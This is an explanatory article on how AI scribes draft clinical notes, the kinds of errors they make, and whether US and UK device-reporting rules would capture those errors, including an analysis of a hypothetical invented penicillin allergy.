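# Postmarket surveillance of clinical AI scribes and what device reporting systems miss

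## How AI scribes write notes and how device failures are reported

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, the account of the visit that goes into the patient's record. UK bodies call it ambient voice technology (AVT). The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. Some drafts include an examination nobody performed, a drug nobody prescribed or other things that never happened. If the clinician misses these entries and signs the note, they look like any others in the record.

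Regulators monitor drugs and medical devices through postmarket surveillance, which means collecting and analysing safety information about a product after it is in use. People disagree about whether AI scribes need it, and in what form. Some would leave scribes that only write documentation outside device law and rely on the signing clinician to catch mistakes. Others want vendors to report failures as device makers do. Some also doubt that reports would reveal most fabricated entries, and want someone to search the notes for them.

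### How widely clinicians use scribes

Doctors have adopted AI scribes quickly. In January 2026 Doximity, an online network for US physicians, found that 29% of the physicians it surveyed used voice-based documentation tools such as ambient listening or AI scribes, up from 20% the previous April. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives nearly the same figure, 28%, up from 21% in 2024, for the use of AI to document billing codes, medical charts or visit notes. That category can include software that never records a conversation, so the agreement between the two surveys may be partly coincidence.

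The adoption rate is higher when counted by hospital. Of the 2,784 US hospitals that keep their records on Epic, the country's largest electronic record system, 62.6% had adopted an ambient tool by June 2025, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). This measure is generous because it counts a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system had installed a tool or was still installing one. It also leaves out the majority of US hospitals, which use other record systems. Kaiser Permanente alone provides a scribe to more than 25,000 doctors, advanced practice providers and pharmacists, KFF Health News reported in *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*.

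UK surveys give different estimates of how many general practitioners (GPs) use AI scribes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 GPs in August 2025 and found that 14% used a scribe and another 39% intended to start. A trade-press article, *AI Scribes Spread Rapidly Across UK Primary Care*, summarises a different survey of 598 GPs, in which 40% were current users (43% after weighting) and a further 23% had used one in the past. Growth may explain some of the gap, but Blease and colleagues recruited through an online doctors' network and describe their respondents as a convenience sample, so the two figures are a poor basis for inferring a trend.

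NHS policy favours wider use of AI scribes. In January 2026 NHS England urged health service organisations to use a new self-certified registry of 19 suppliers (*NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care*, 2026). *Ambient voice technology in health care* (Shand and Morris, 2026) describes adoption in outpatient clinics and emergency departments as well as in general practice.

### One consultation, from microphone to record

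Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, followed clinicians using two scribes in English general practices and hospital clinics. One worked inside the electronic record on the clinician's desktop computer. The other ran on a mobile phone and had no link to the record. The routine was much the same with both: the clinician greeted the patient, asked permission to record, switched the scribe on, and from then on mostly refrained from typing. (Not everyone asks. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 63% of GPs who used a scribe said they routinely obtained consent.)

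The first step, audio capture, limits what the note can contain because a microphone picks up only what people say. Dina Capalongo, a primary care doctor in Pennsylvania, told KFF Health News that she now has to announce what she is doing and finding during a physical examination. When she listens to the carotid artery in the neck, for example, she might say that she hears no "bruit", a murmur that can indicate narrowing of the artery. Genevieve Melton-Meaux, a professor of colon and rectal surgery in Minnesota, considers it insensitive to narrate an uncomfortable examination to a frightened patient, and instead records the findings from memory after the visit.

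Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text. A related step, speaker diarization, works out who said what. In *Beyond Time Saved*, a viewpoint article on how health systems evaluate scribes, Ekstrom (2026) points out that speech recognition is less accurate for some racial and dialect groups, and that errors from every earlier stage compound in the finished note.

A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible wording, then drafts the note from the transcript. The model selects and rewrites more than it transcribes, sorting the conversation into a history, examination findings, an assessment and a plan. It drops small talk but should keep a passing remark about a relative's recent cancer diagnosis, since that may bear on the patient's own risk. Any of these choices can make the note an inaccurate record of the visit.

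After the patient leaves, the clinician checks, corrects and signs the draft. Users of the phone-based scribe also had to copy and paste the text into the patient's record, which Cresswell and colleagues regard as a safety risk in itself.

An error in a signed note can spread to other documents. Scribes can produce patient letters, referrals and discharge letters from the same consultation, and a scribe linked to the electronic record can fill in parts of it directly. Ekstrom writes that handoffs between clinicians, billing codes and the medicolegal record also depend on the note. Suppose a draft names a drug the patient does not take, and the doctor signs it. The error may pass into the medication list, then into a referral letter, then into a hospital's own record. A doctor who opens the chart six months later sees a signed entry that two other documents appear to confirm, though all three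 repeat the same error from one draft.

### Four ways a note can go wrong

A *fabrication* is a statement in a note that has no basis in anything said, done or recorded. Many sources call it a hallucination. In a typical case from KFF Health News, the note listed a plan to refer the patient to a neurologist, or to see the patient again in two weeks, when the doctor had mentioned neither. Fabrications arise mainly at the drafting step. A language model produces text that is likely in context, and in many real notes a referral follows a headache and normal findings follow an examination heading. Speech recognition can also contribute, since it sometimes outputs words nobody spoke.

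An *omission* is a clinically relevant fact from the consultation that the note leaves out. For example, a patient with back pain mentions, while talking about her garden, that her left foot has gone numb, but the draft records only the back pain. In this case, the language model discarded the remark. Omissions can also begin earlier. If the doctor never said an examination finding aloud, or stopped recording before the patient's last question at the door, no later step can recover the missing information.

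In a *substitution*, something real enters the note in the wrong form. For example, the doctor says "hydralazine", a drug for high blood pressure, and the note says "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine. Speech recognition usually causes errors like this, because the two names sound alike. Diarization can also cause substitutions. If a patient's sister says "I had breast cancer" during the visit and the software attributes the sentence to the patient, the note wrongly gives the patient a history of cancer. Ekstrom lists this kind of wrong attribution among the plausible failures because it could quietly redirect the doctor's thinking about the diagnosis.

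*Lost negation* turns a statement into its opposite. Capalongo says she hears no bruit, and the note lists a bruit. Speech recognition can miss the word "no" because it is short, or the language model can drop it while condensing a long sentence. This error deserves separate treatment from other substitutions because nearly everything in the false entry is accurate. The artery is right and the examination took place, so a tired reader who remembers it may well see what she expects and miss the error.

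These errors don't affect patients while the note is still a draft. The clinician's review removes some of them, and many of the rest are harmless. For example, a patient can clear up an invented two-week follow-up with a phone call. The most important errors are *care-affecting fabrications*, which remain after review and change a later decision about the patient. A note that records a normal neurological examination that nobody performed could convince the next doctor that the patient doesn't need one.

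### Passive reporting, active surveillance and the denominator

There are two ways to find such failures once a product is in use. *Passive reporting* relies on users, patients or manufacturers to notice a problem and report it. *Active surveillance* means checking a defined set of uses for problems, whether or not anyone has complained. For scribes, passive reporting might mean a doctor filling in a form about an invented drug in a note. Active surveillance might mean drawing 500 signed notes at random every month and comparing each with its recording.

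The *denominator* is the number of uses in which a failure could have occurred. Without it, a count of failures can't be turned into a rate. Suppose a vendor has received ten reports of invented drugs. If clinicians signed 1,000 notes over the same period, that is one report for every 100 notes; if they signed a million, it is one for every 100,000. There may also have been more than ten failures, since some may have gone unnoticed or unreported. An active system has a known denominator because the people running it choose which notes to check and know how many they checked.

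The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives over two million reports a year of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions suspected to involve medical devices. In its overview, *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, the agency calls this a "passive surveillance system" and warns that nobody can determine from the reports alone how common an event is or what caused it. Its reasons include under-reporting, inaccurate reports and a lack of information about how often people use each device.

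Adoption figures for scribes do not supply the missing number because they count doctors or hospitals. A doctor who tried a scribe twice last month counts the same as one who uses it for thirty patients a day. Counts of consultations exist for some individual deployments. One Permanente evaluation in Ekstrom's tabulation covers about 2.5 million encounters over roughly 12 months. At that volume, even a failure in one of every 10,000 notes would produce about 250 faulty notes a year.

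### Who must report a device failure in the United States

Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out who must send the FDA a *medical device report*. It applies to manufacturers, importers and "device user facilities", a term that covers hospitals, nursing homes, ambulatory surgical facilities and outpatient diagnostic or treatment facilities. The table is based on the summary in the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. Except for the annual summary, each deadline runs from the day the organisation becomes aware of the event.

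| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause or contribute to either if it recurred | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that requires remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 work days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
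| Importer | Malfunction likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury if it recurred | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| User facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| User facility | Annual summary of its death and serious injury reports | FDA | 1 January |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a *serious injury* as one that threatens life, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs medical or surgical intervention to prevent permanent impairment or damage. An unnecessary blood test or a wasted appointment does not meet that definition. A *malfunction* is a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the specifications include every claim in the product's labelling. A device may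 have "caused or contributed" to an injury even where user error played a part. If a scribe were legally a device, a doctor's failure to spot an invented drug before signing the note would not by itself exempt the resulting injury from reporting.

User facilities must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions. A hospital that finds a fabricated diagnosis in a note before it hurts anyone may tell the FDA or the manufacturer, or it may just correct the note. Physicians' offices have no reporting duty at all, because the regulation excludes them from the definition of a user facility. The category includes group practices, dentists' offices and the offices of health maintenance organisations, so the exemption covers much of the ordinary outpatient work in which doctors use scribes.

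The manufacturer therefore has the heaviest duties. Under *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated text of the rule, it must report on information "from any source", investigate each event and evaluate the cause. It must also keep a file of complaints, including spoken ones, and assess whether each describes a reportable event. The FDA lets eligible manufacturers send some malfunction reports as quarterly summaries.

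Reporting is voluntary for everyone else. The FDA encourages clinicians, patients and carers to report through MedWatch, its safety reporting programme. Their reports go into MAUDE, the public database that also holds the mandatory reports. A combined system called AEMS is due to replace MAUDE.

Each of these duties begins only when someone learns of a reportable event. For a manufacturer, that person can be any employee, and for a hospital, it must be one of its medical personnel. If everyone believes a fabricated entry is true, the duty to report it never begins, however much harm results.

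Anyone in the UK can report a problem with a medical device, including software and AI, through the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency's (MHRA) Yellow Card scheme. But the MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme* directs most device reports from Scotland to a separate system. The agency has urged GP practices to use the scheme to report inaccuracies in AI tools. It specifically warned them about hallucinations in software that transcribes and summarises appointments, according to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*.

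The American reporting duties apply only to products that are legally devices. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), adverse event reporting is one of the controls that apply to devices in every risk class, but the FDA has no authority over software that falls outside the statutory definition. The 21st Century Cures Act narrowed that definition to exclude, among other categories, software for the administrative support of a health care facility and software that serves as an electronic patient record. The manufacturer's stated purpose for a product, its *intended purpose*, largely determines whether it is a device. Many documentation scribes fall outside the definition, so their vendors have no duty under Part 803 to report a fabricated diagnosis, even if they learn of one.

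## The case for leaving documentation scribes outside device regulation

Those who would leave documentation scribes outside device law argue that drafting a note is secretarial work, since the doctor still makes the diagnosis and chooses the drug. The same doctor was in the room and reads the draft before signing it, so is the person best placed to catch an invented entry. Device law would add cost and delay to a tool that saves clinicians effort. Notes that clinicians write themselves also contain mistakes, and no regulator asks for a report on each one. On this view, a fabrication is a documentation error like any other, and the hospital or practice that keeps the record should deal with it.

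### What clinicians gain from scribes

The argument about cost and delay depends on scribes being useful, and the best evidence on this comes from a few randomised trials. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe, Nabla, or their usual note-writing. After two months, Nabla had reduced the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The reduction with DAX was 1.7%, too small to distinguish from chance. Workload and burnout scores mostly improved with both products, but the researchers want larger trials to confirm this. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the averages probably understate the time saved in visits where they did.

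A smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin randomised 66 clinicians into three waves of 22. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports a clinically meaningful fall in burnout scores. Professional fulfilment did not rise significantly, according to a summary of the trial by the medical news site Consultant360.

Studies with weaker designs tend to report larger effects. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, 263 clinicians in six US health systems tried a scribe for 30 days, and burnout among those in outpatient clinics fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The study had no comparison group, so some of the fall may reflect novelty or the expectation of feeling better. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports larger time savings among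 clinicians who used a scribe in more than half their visits, but only 32% of users did. Time spent on records outside working hours did not differ significantly between the groups.

A systematic review from August 2026, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence that scribes save time as low certainty. Its pooled estimate favours scribes, but the confidence interval runs from a large saving to a moderate loss. For burnout, the range of effects expected in a new setting includes no effect. Scribes probably help many clinicians somewhat, and a rule that kept scribes out of clinics would do real harm. But the evidence does not show a benefit large enough to settle the question of oversight by itself.

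### The MHRA's intended-purpose test

The UK regulator, the MHRA, adopted much of the argument from purpose on 29 July 2026, in guidance on how existing device law applies to scribes in England, Wales and Scotland. Under that guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The MHRA looks for that intention in the labelling, instructions for use and promotional material, including websites and adverts. A product is not a device merely because it is used in a clinic or contains a language model.

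The guidance classifies five of its nine examples as non-devices: software that produces a transcript, a summary, structured entries for problem and medication lists, clinical codes matched to spoken terms, or a draft discharge summary or letter. In each case a clinician reviews the output. This exclusion is wide because an error in one note can reach other clinicians through medication lists and letters, and software that drafts these documents stays outside device law as long as it recommends nothing new.

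The other four examples are devices. The table compares three of them with example 2, the ordinary scribe.

| Example | What the product does | How the manufacturer presents it | Device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Summarises the consultation for a clinician to review before it enters the record | Help with documentation | No |
| 6 | Summarises the consultation and, on request, adds "insights" that suggest diagnoses, follow-up or treatment | Documentation only, with disclaimers, but the sales material discusses the insights | Yes |
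| 7 | The same as example 2 | A product that "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes" | Yes |
| 8 | Saves transcripts to the record without review, decides which follow-up tests are necessary and orders them | An agent that acts without a clinician's confirmation | Yes |

Under Example 6, a manufacturer cannot avoid device regulation by printing "not for diagnosis" beside a diagnostic feature. Example 8 is harder to interpret because it combines unreviewed notes with autonomous test orders, and either might be the deciding feature. The law firm Bristows, in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, reads the example as implying that a scribe that files its notes without review would be a device even if it ordered no tests, but adds that the MHRA does not confirm this.

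The products in examples 2 and 7 function identically but are regulated differently because of how they are marketed. If both inserted a fabricated normal neurological examination into one note in every thousand, their patients would face the same risk. But only the manufacturer in example 7 must run a postmarket surveillance system and report serious incidents to the MHRA. It could presumably shed those duties by rewriting its website and brochures, without changing the software.

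This result can reasonably be defended. Device law treats other software the same way, and a regulator cannot base a product's legal status on every use that buyers might find for it. Claims also affect behaviour, since a doctor who has been told that a summary guides diagnosis may rely on it more than one who thinks of it as typing. But this defence covers only the doctor who uses the scribe, because another doctor who later relies on the note has not seen the manufacturer's claims.

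The MHRA calls fabrication a well-known behaviour of generative AI with "potentially broad impact" in these products, and it expects manufacturers to reduce the risk through design before they resort to warnings. Yet an unintended output does not by itself give a product a new intended purpose, so a scribe that invents a diagnosis has malfunctioned but has not become a diagnostic device. This is a sensible reading of the law, but it means that fabrications alone, however many, would not bring the product under the MHRA's supervision.

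It is also unclear how the MHRA could enforce its expectations about design, since Bristows points out that the agency has no jurisdiction over software that is not a device. Bristows suggests the expectations might still matter because the MHRA might treat a failure to restrict a scribe's functions as an implied medical claim, which would make the scribe a device. It also suggests that the failure might breach an NHS clinical safety standard and cause the manufacturer to lose its NHS customers.

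Features added later can change a product's regulatory status. The MHRA warns that manufacturers can quickly extend software built on a flexible language model, and tells them to reassess it with every change. A scribe could enter a hospital as example 2 and become example 6 after an update. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether that has happened, and would take on new duties if it decided that it had.

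### How NHS England changed its position

NHS England had previously read the law more strictly. Its April 2025 guidance, as Madelin Sinclair McAusland summarised it in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, treated AI transcribers as devices if they produced summaries that clinicians used for a medical purpose. Clinicians use almost every consultation summary to care for the patient, so this covered nearly the whole market. Bristows concludes that NHS England in effect considered all these products devices, and says the resulting uncertainty delayed adoption.

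The stricter reading also shaped purchasing. In a notice to suppliers, NHS England (2025) made Class I device status, the lowest risk class, a condition of joining its registry. NHS England dropped this condition with the new guidance. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA to NHS leaders, states that some products intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft correspondence or suggest codes for review are not devices. The underlying regulations had not changed. The Royal College of Physicians objected to the new position.

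NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, revised on the same day, sets requirements for scribes used in the NHS even if they fall outside device law. The supplier must complete a clinical safety case under the DCB0129 standard. The organisation that deploys the scribe does its own safety work under a companion standard, DCB0160, which includes a log of hazards and a plan for monitoring them. Suppliers must also pass the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a set of checks for digital health products. Suppliers must comply during pilots too, which may last no more than four months.

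Once the scribe is in use, clinicians must approve its output before anyone acts on it. The organisation should keep auditing notes, review incident reports and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Staff should report safety concerns through local systems that feed a national NHS database of patient safety events. According to the joint letter, contracts should also give NHS bodies the right to monitor performance and audit compliance, including when the supplier updates its AI model.

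On paper, this goes further than passive reporting. An NHS trust that followed it fully would be doing a form of active surveillance on products that device law does not cover. This is the best evidence that scribes can be monitored without being regulated as devices.

However, the guidance does not specify a sample size for the audits, define the errors auditors should count or set an error rate at which a trust should stop using a product. NHS England has promised further guidance on evaluation and monitoring during 2026 and 2027. Its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* now lists 30 suppliers, but NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and leaves all assurance to the local organisation. A four-doctor general practice probably has nobody who can design a good audit, though a large teaching hospital may.

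### The American exclusions

American law leads to a similar result, though less certainly. The 21st Century Cures Act put its software exclusions in section 520(o) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) reproduces the wording. A software function is not a device if its maker intends it "for administrative support of a health care facility". The statute's examples include billing, appointment schedules, admissions, inventory and laboratory workflow.

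The list does not mention clinical notes. However, it is introduced by the word "including", so it is not exhaustive, and a vendor can argue that drafting a note is paperwork like the other tasks. The counterargument is that most of the listed tasks involve running a facility, whereas a note records one patient's illness and treatment. *Step 2*, an FDA web tool for developers, does little to resolve this. It describes software for administrative support as "likely not a device", but developers must first decide whether their software provides administrative support.

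The exclusion for electronic patient records fits scribes rather badly. It covers software that transfers, stores, converts or displays the equivalent of a paper chart. The records must also be part of certified health information technology, and the software must not interpret or analyse them for diagnosis or treatment. A scribe composes new text, which is different from storing or displaying it. A phone app with no connection to the record system might also fail the certification condition.

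Section 520(o) separately excludes decision-support software, which helps professionals with prevention, diagnosis or treatment, if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains them. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals from the body or from laboratory tests. It must work from medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision or offer recommendations. The professional must also be able to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

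The example closest to a scribe in the FDA's guidance is a program that takes a radiologist's written findings and proposes a summary for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against such a program if a professional reviews, revises and finalises the text. It would enforce them if the program analysed the image itself or based its recommendation on sources that nobody could verify. The guidance also mentions patient summaries, such as discharge papers, as a form of decision support, but it does not mention AI scribes.

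FDA officials said at a public briefing in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that software built on a large language model can meet the criterion on independent review if it gives the professional enough information. They also said that software that analyses the sound of a patient's voice to make recommendations about mental illness would probably not qualify for the exclusion. A vendor that added such a feature to a scribe would therefore probably be adding a device function, even if the note-taking function stayed exempt.

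The FDA still has not told vendors directly whether ordinary scribes fall outside device regulation. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the guidance does not cover the wider range of documentation tools, so developers must assess each function themselves. In an earlier commentary, Covington said the FDA had once described some functions that facilitate clinical documentation as administrative support. If that still holds, a plain scribe does not have to meet the four criteria. This is the best support for the exemption in the FDA's own words, but it is an earlier description of certain functions, not a ruling on scribes.

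Under section 520(o)(3), the government can bring excluded software back within the device definition if it finds that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must give notice and take comments before issuing a final order. The Cures Act also requires a report every two years on the risks and benefits of excluded software, and the FDA has requested comments for the 2026 edition, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. But vendors of exempt scribes do not have to submit reports, so the agency could lack the information it needs to show that the exemption is a mistake.

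### Industry's case, and what device status would cost

The trade association techUK, which represents Britain's technology industry, welcomed the MHRA's decision. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), it argues that most scribes on the market are administrative tools and that treating them as devices "was always a cautionary, interim position". It wants regulation to be proportionate to risk and objects to any framework that would put the same requirements on a scribe and a diagnostic imaging algorithm. It also notes that NHS buyers can still require device status as a condition of purchase.

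The comparison with imaging algorithms overstates the burden in Britain, where device law sorts products by risk. Under the MHRA's guidance, a scribe that is a device falls into Class I unless it allows direct diagnosis, for example by giving the probability that a patient has a disease. In that case it moves to Class IIa and, unlike a Class I product, needs certification from an outside body. The 19 suppliers on the NHS registry in January 2026 joined when Class I status was a condition of entry. Device status, at least in Class I, therefore did not drive out all suppliers, although it may have discouraged other companies from applying.

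The argument is stronger in the United States. Most AI devices have fallen into Class II, where manufacturers generally need FDA clearance before selling a device. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI as of June 2026, so a scribe vendor would have no obvious precedent to follow. Changes to a device can also require a new submission unless the FDA has accepted a plan for them in advance. A company that replaces its language model every few months could spend a lot of time waiting for permission, perhaps while doctors kept using a version that makes more errors than the one under review.

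According to RAPS, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb argues that decision support tools should not need premarket review if they add to the information available to clinicians without making autonomous diagnoses or treatment decisions. The American Hospital Association has urged the FDA not to create barriers to adopting decision support. Neither was writing specifically about scribes. Gottlieb's objection is to premarket review, and a company can oppose that while accepting a duty to report failures after sale.

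### If clinicians check drafts badly

This position depends largely on clinicians reviewing the scribe's notes. Every non-device example in the MHRA's guidance includes this review, and NHS England relies on it as a safeguard. Whether clinicians catch fabrications has to be tested, but how much difference it makes can be worked out beforehand.

If one draft in 200 contains a fabrication that would be serious if it reached the record, a health system that produces a million drafts a year will have 5,000 of them. About 250 will enter the record if clinicians catch 95%, and 2,500 if they catch half. The software is the same in both cases, but the risk to patients is ten times greater in the second. These invented numbers illustrate only that no one can call a scribe low-risk without knowing how well its users check its drafts.

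The legal argument largely holds even when doctors review drafts poorly. In both the UK and the US, the exemption depends on what the manufacturer intends, and a manufacturer can intend careful review whether or not it happens. A scribe does not become a device because a doctor signs each draft after a three-second glance. But the claim that scribes are safe enough to leave outside device regulation depends on review working in practice, and neither the MHRA's test nor section 520(o) measures whether it does.

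Even before looking at the data, there are reasons to doubt that clinicians will reliably catch errors in draft notes. In its decision-support guidance, the FDA describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions, and takes it into account when deciding whether a professional can really review software's advice. A clinician reading a fluent draft note at the end of a long clinic seems open to the same bias. Unlike users of many decision-support tools, the clinician heard the conversation, but memory of it fades and is of little use for details the clinician never noticed.

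Careful review also reduces the time saving that makes scribes attractive. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that in simulated primary care visits, documentation took up 36.3% of the visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one, though the visits as a whole were not significantly shorter. Comparing every sentence with the transcript would use some of the time saved, so clinicians who want to keep all of it have a reason to skim. A health system that counts on both careful review and the full saving may be overestimating how much time scribes save.

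If clinicians' own notes are bad enough, a scribe could improve the record even with mediocre review. Showing this would require comparing the number and seriousness of errors in signed notes written with and without a scribe. Even if scribes did better on average, a faulty software update could put the same invented finding into notes at every hospital that uses the product, whereas a doctor who habitually records examinations that never took place affects only their own patients. Each clinician might see the software's error once and correct it as an oddity, leaving nobody in a position to notice the pattern.

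Weak review therefore weakens the case against monitoring scribes more than the case against approving them before sale. A duty to report a known fabrication would not delay a launch or an update. But current device law combines that duty with registration, quality-system rules and, for some products, premarket review. Someone who thinks those other requirements are excessive for a note-taking tool can oppose regulating scribes as devices and still want their failures reported.

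## The case for making scribe failures reportable

Critics of the exemption want someone besides the signing clinician to be accountable for a scribe's mistakes. Some would classify scribes as devices, which would require manufacturers to report failures. Others have set up channels that accept reports about any AI tool, whatever its legal status.

### What the critics object to

The Royal College of Physicians, a UK professional body for doctors, objects to the MHRA's guidance because a scribe does more than take dictation. To summarise a consultation, the software has to identify, interpret and rank what people said, and the college calls such products "inference machines". The college argues that once doctors use the summary to choose a diagnosis or treatment, the software is giving "decision support in all but name".

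This is a fair description of how scribes work, but it doesn't show that the MHRA misread the law. A human scribe also decides what to leave out of a note, and the legal test depends on what the manufacturer claims. The college's main objection is to the test itself, because similar products could face different rules depending on their marketing.

The college also expects clinicians and trusts, the NHS bodies that run hospitals, to bear more of the responsibility for inaccurate notes. They already bear much of it. Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal disputes, advises them that they are responsible for the accuracy of notes written by transcription software. NHS England warns that a trust may be liable by default for a negligence claim if nobody can identify another liable party or if the supplier lacks cover, although the trust could still pursue the supplier. The warning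 applies to AI products in general, so classifying scribes as devices would not remove this risk.

Device status would have more effect on who investigates. A device manufacturer has to find out why a serious incident happened and send the regulator its conclusions. When a scribe is not a device, that work falls to a clinician or trust that can't inspect the language model and doesn't know whether other hospitals have had the same failure.

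Anne Kinderlerer, the college's clinical digital health lead, predicts that light regulation now will lead to failures, a loss of confidence and harsher rules later. She also fears that the exemption will leave the NHS with tools that cannot work together. This second argument is less convincing, because NHS England tells trusts to buy scribes that connect to their electronic records whether or not the product counts as a device.

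The guidance also dismayed other doctors and patient advocates, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, who say it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products that nobody has trained them to assess. One of their technical worries is "lossy compression", in which the software discards sound it classes as unimportant before transcribing the rest. If this removed a quiet "no", the word would be missing from both the transcript and the note, so a doctor comparing them would not find the error.

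When NHS England listed its first 19 suppliers, two British Medical Association officials, David Strain and Mark Coley, called it an "impulsive rollout of 19 medical devices" without evaluation in a busy clinic. The Medical Republic's *NHS gives the go ahead to 19 AI scribes* quotes their remarks. All 19 suppliers had to have Class I status at the time, so device status did not reassure these critics. Its main value here would be the duties it places on the manufacturer after sale.

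### An invented penicillin allergy

In a hypothetical case, a woman sees her family doctor about a knee injury, and nobody mentions allergies. The scribe's draft lists a penicillin allergy. The doctor reads the paragraph about the knee, skims the rest and signs, and the entry passes into the patient's allergy list. Eight months later she goes into hospital with a serious infection. The hospital doctor sees the allergy and prescribes an alternative to penicillin that works less well. The patient recovers, but spends four more days in hospital than she would have on penicillin.

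The table shows what each party would have to do if it learned the full story.

| Status of the scribe | Manufacturer | Family doctor | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device in the US | Reports to the FDA within 30 days if the event meets the test for a serious injury or reportable malfunction | No duty | Reports to the manufacturer within 10 work days, but only if the harm is a serious injury |
| Device in Great Britain | Reports to the MHRA, usually within 15 days | Encouraged to send a Yellow Card | Encouraged to send a Yellow Card |
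| Not a device, in the US | No duty under device law | Voluntary report | Voluntary report |
| Not a device, in England | No duty under device law | Expected to use the local NHS incident system | Expected to use the local NHS incident system |

In the United States, quite possibly nobody would have to report this. Four extra days in hospital do not by themselves meet the FDA's definition of a serious injury. Without a serious injury, the hospital has no duty to report, and the family doctor's office is exempt anyway. The manufacturer might still have to report a malfunction, but it could argue that a repeat would be unlikely to injure anyone seriously because most invented allergies do no harm. It could then keep the complaint in its own files.

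The British definitions are broader. *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024*, which now govern reporting, define a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to death or a serious deterioration in health. A longer hospital stay counts as a serious deterioration. The MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* gives inappropriate treatment as an example of indirect harm, so the harm can still count even though a doctor chose the antibiotic. The manufacturer would have 15 days to report, or 10 if its risk analysis had not covered this kind of harm.

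The manufacturer might reply that its instructions tell doctors to check every draft, which would make this the doctor's error. The error might still be reportable, because the MHRA wants reports of user errors when poor design or unclear instructions contributed to them. The agency also wants manufacturers to report faults that could have caused serious harm if a user had not caught them in a check before use. Read literally, that would include an invented allergy that the doctor deleted from the draft. It is unclear whether the MHRA would apply the rule to scribes in this way. The MHRA's *Examples of incidents to report under the vigilance system* describes 29 cases, including an AI tool that misses an abnormality on an x-ray and an image archive that delays a diagnosis, but none involves a scribe.

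Most chances to lose the report come before anyone applies these definitions. The family doctor does not know that the entry exists, and the hospital doctor has no reason to doubt it. A pharmacist might ask about the allergy and hear from the patient that she has taken penicillin all her life. The note has the doctor's signature and may not mention a scribe, so the pharmacist may delete the entry, assuming that someone mixed up two patients.

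Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research centre at the US hospital system MedStar Health, regards this kind of misattribution as a serious weakness of reporting. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), he says frontline staff may blame a safety problem on something completely different from the AI that caused it. Even a pharmacist who suspected the scribe might not know which product the family doctor used. Correcting the allergy list takes a minute and protects this patient, so the pharmacist may well do that without reporting the error.

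### What Great Britain's 2025 rules add

The 2024 regulations took effect on 16 June 2025. They require device manufacturers to report serious incidents and also "to proactively collect and review experience" with their devices, which is how the regulations define postmarket surveillance. Each manufacturer must write a plan for collecting complaints, incidents and user feedback. The plan must set thresholds for reconsidering the product's risks and name the statistical method for detecting a significant rise in incidents. The regulations also cut the standard deadline for reporting a serious incident from 30 days to 15.

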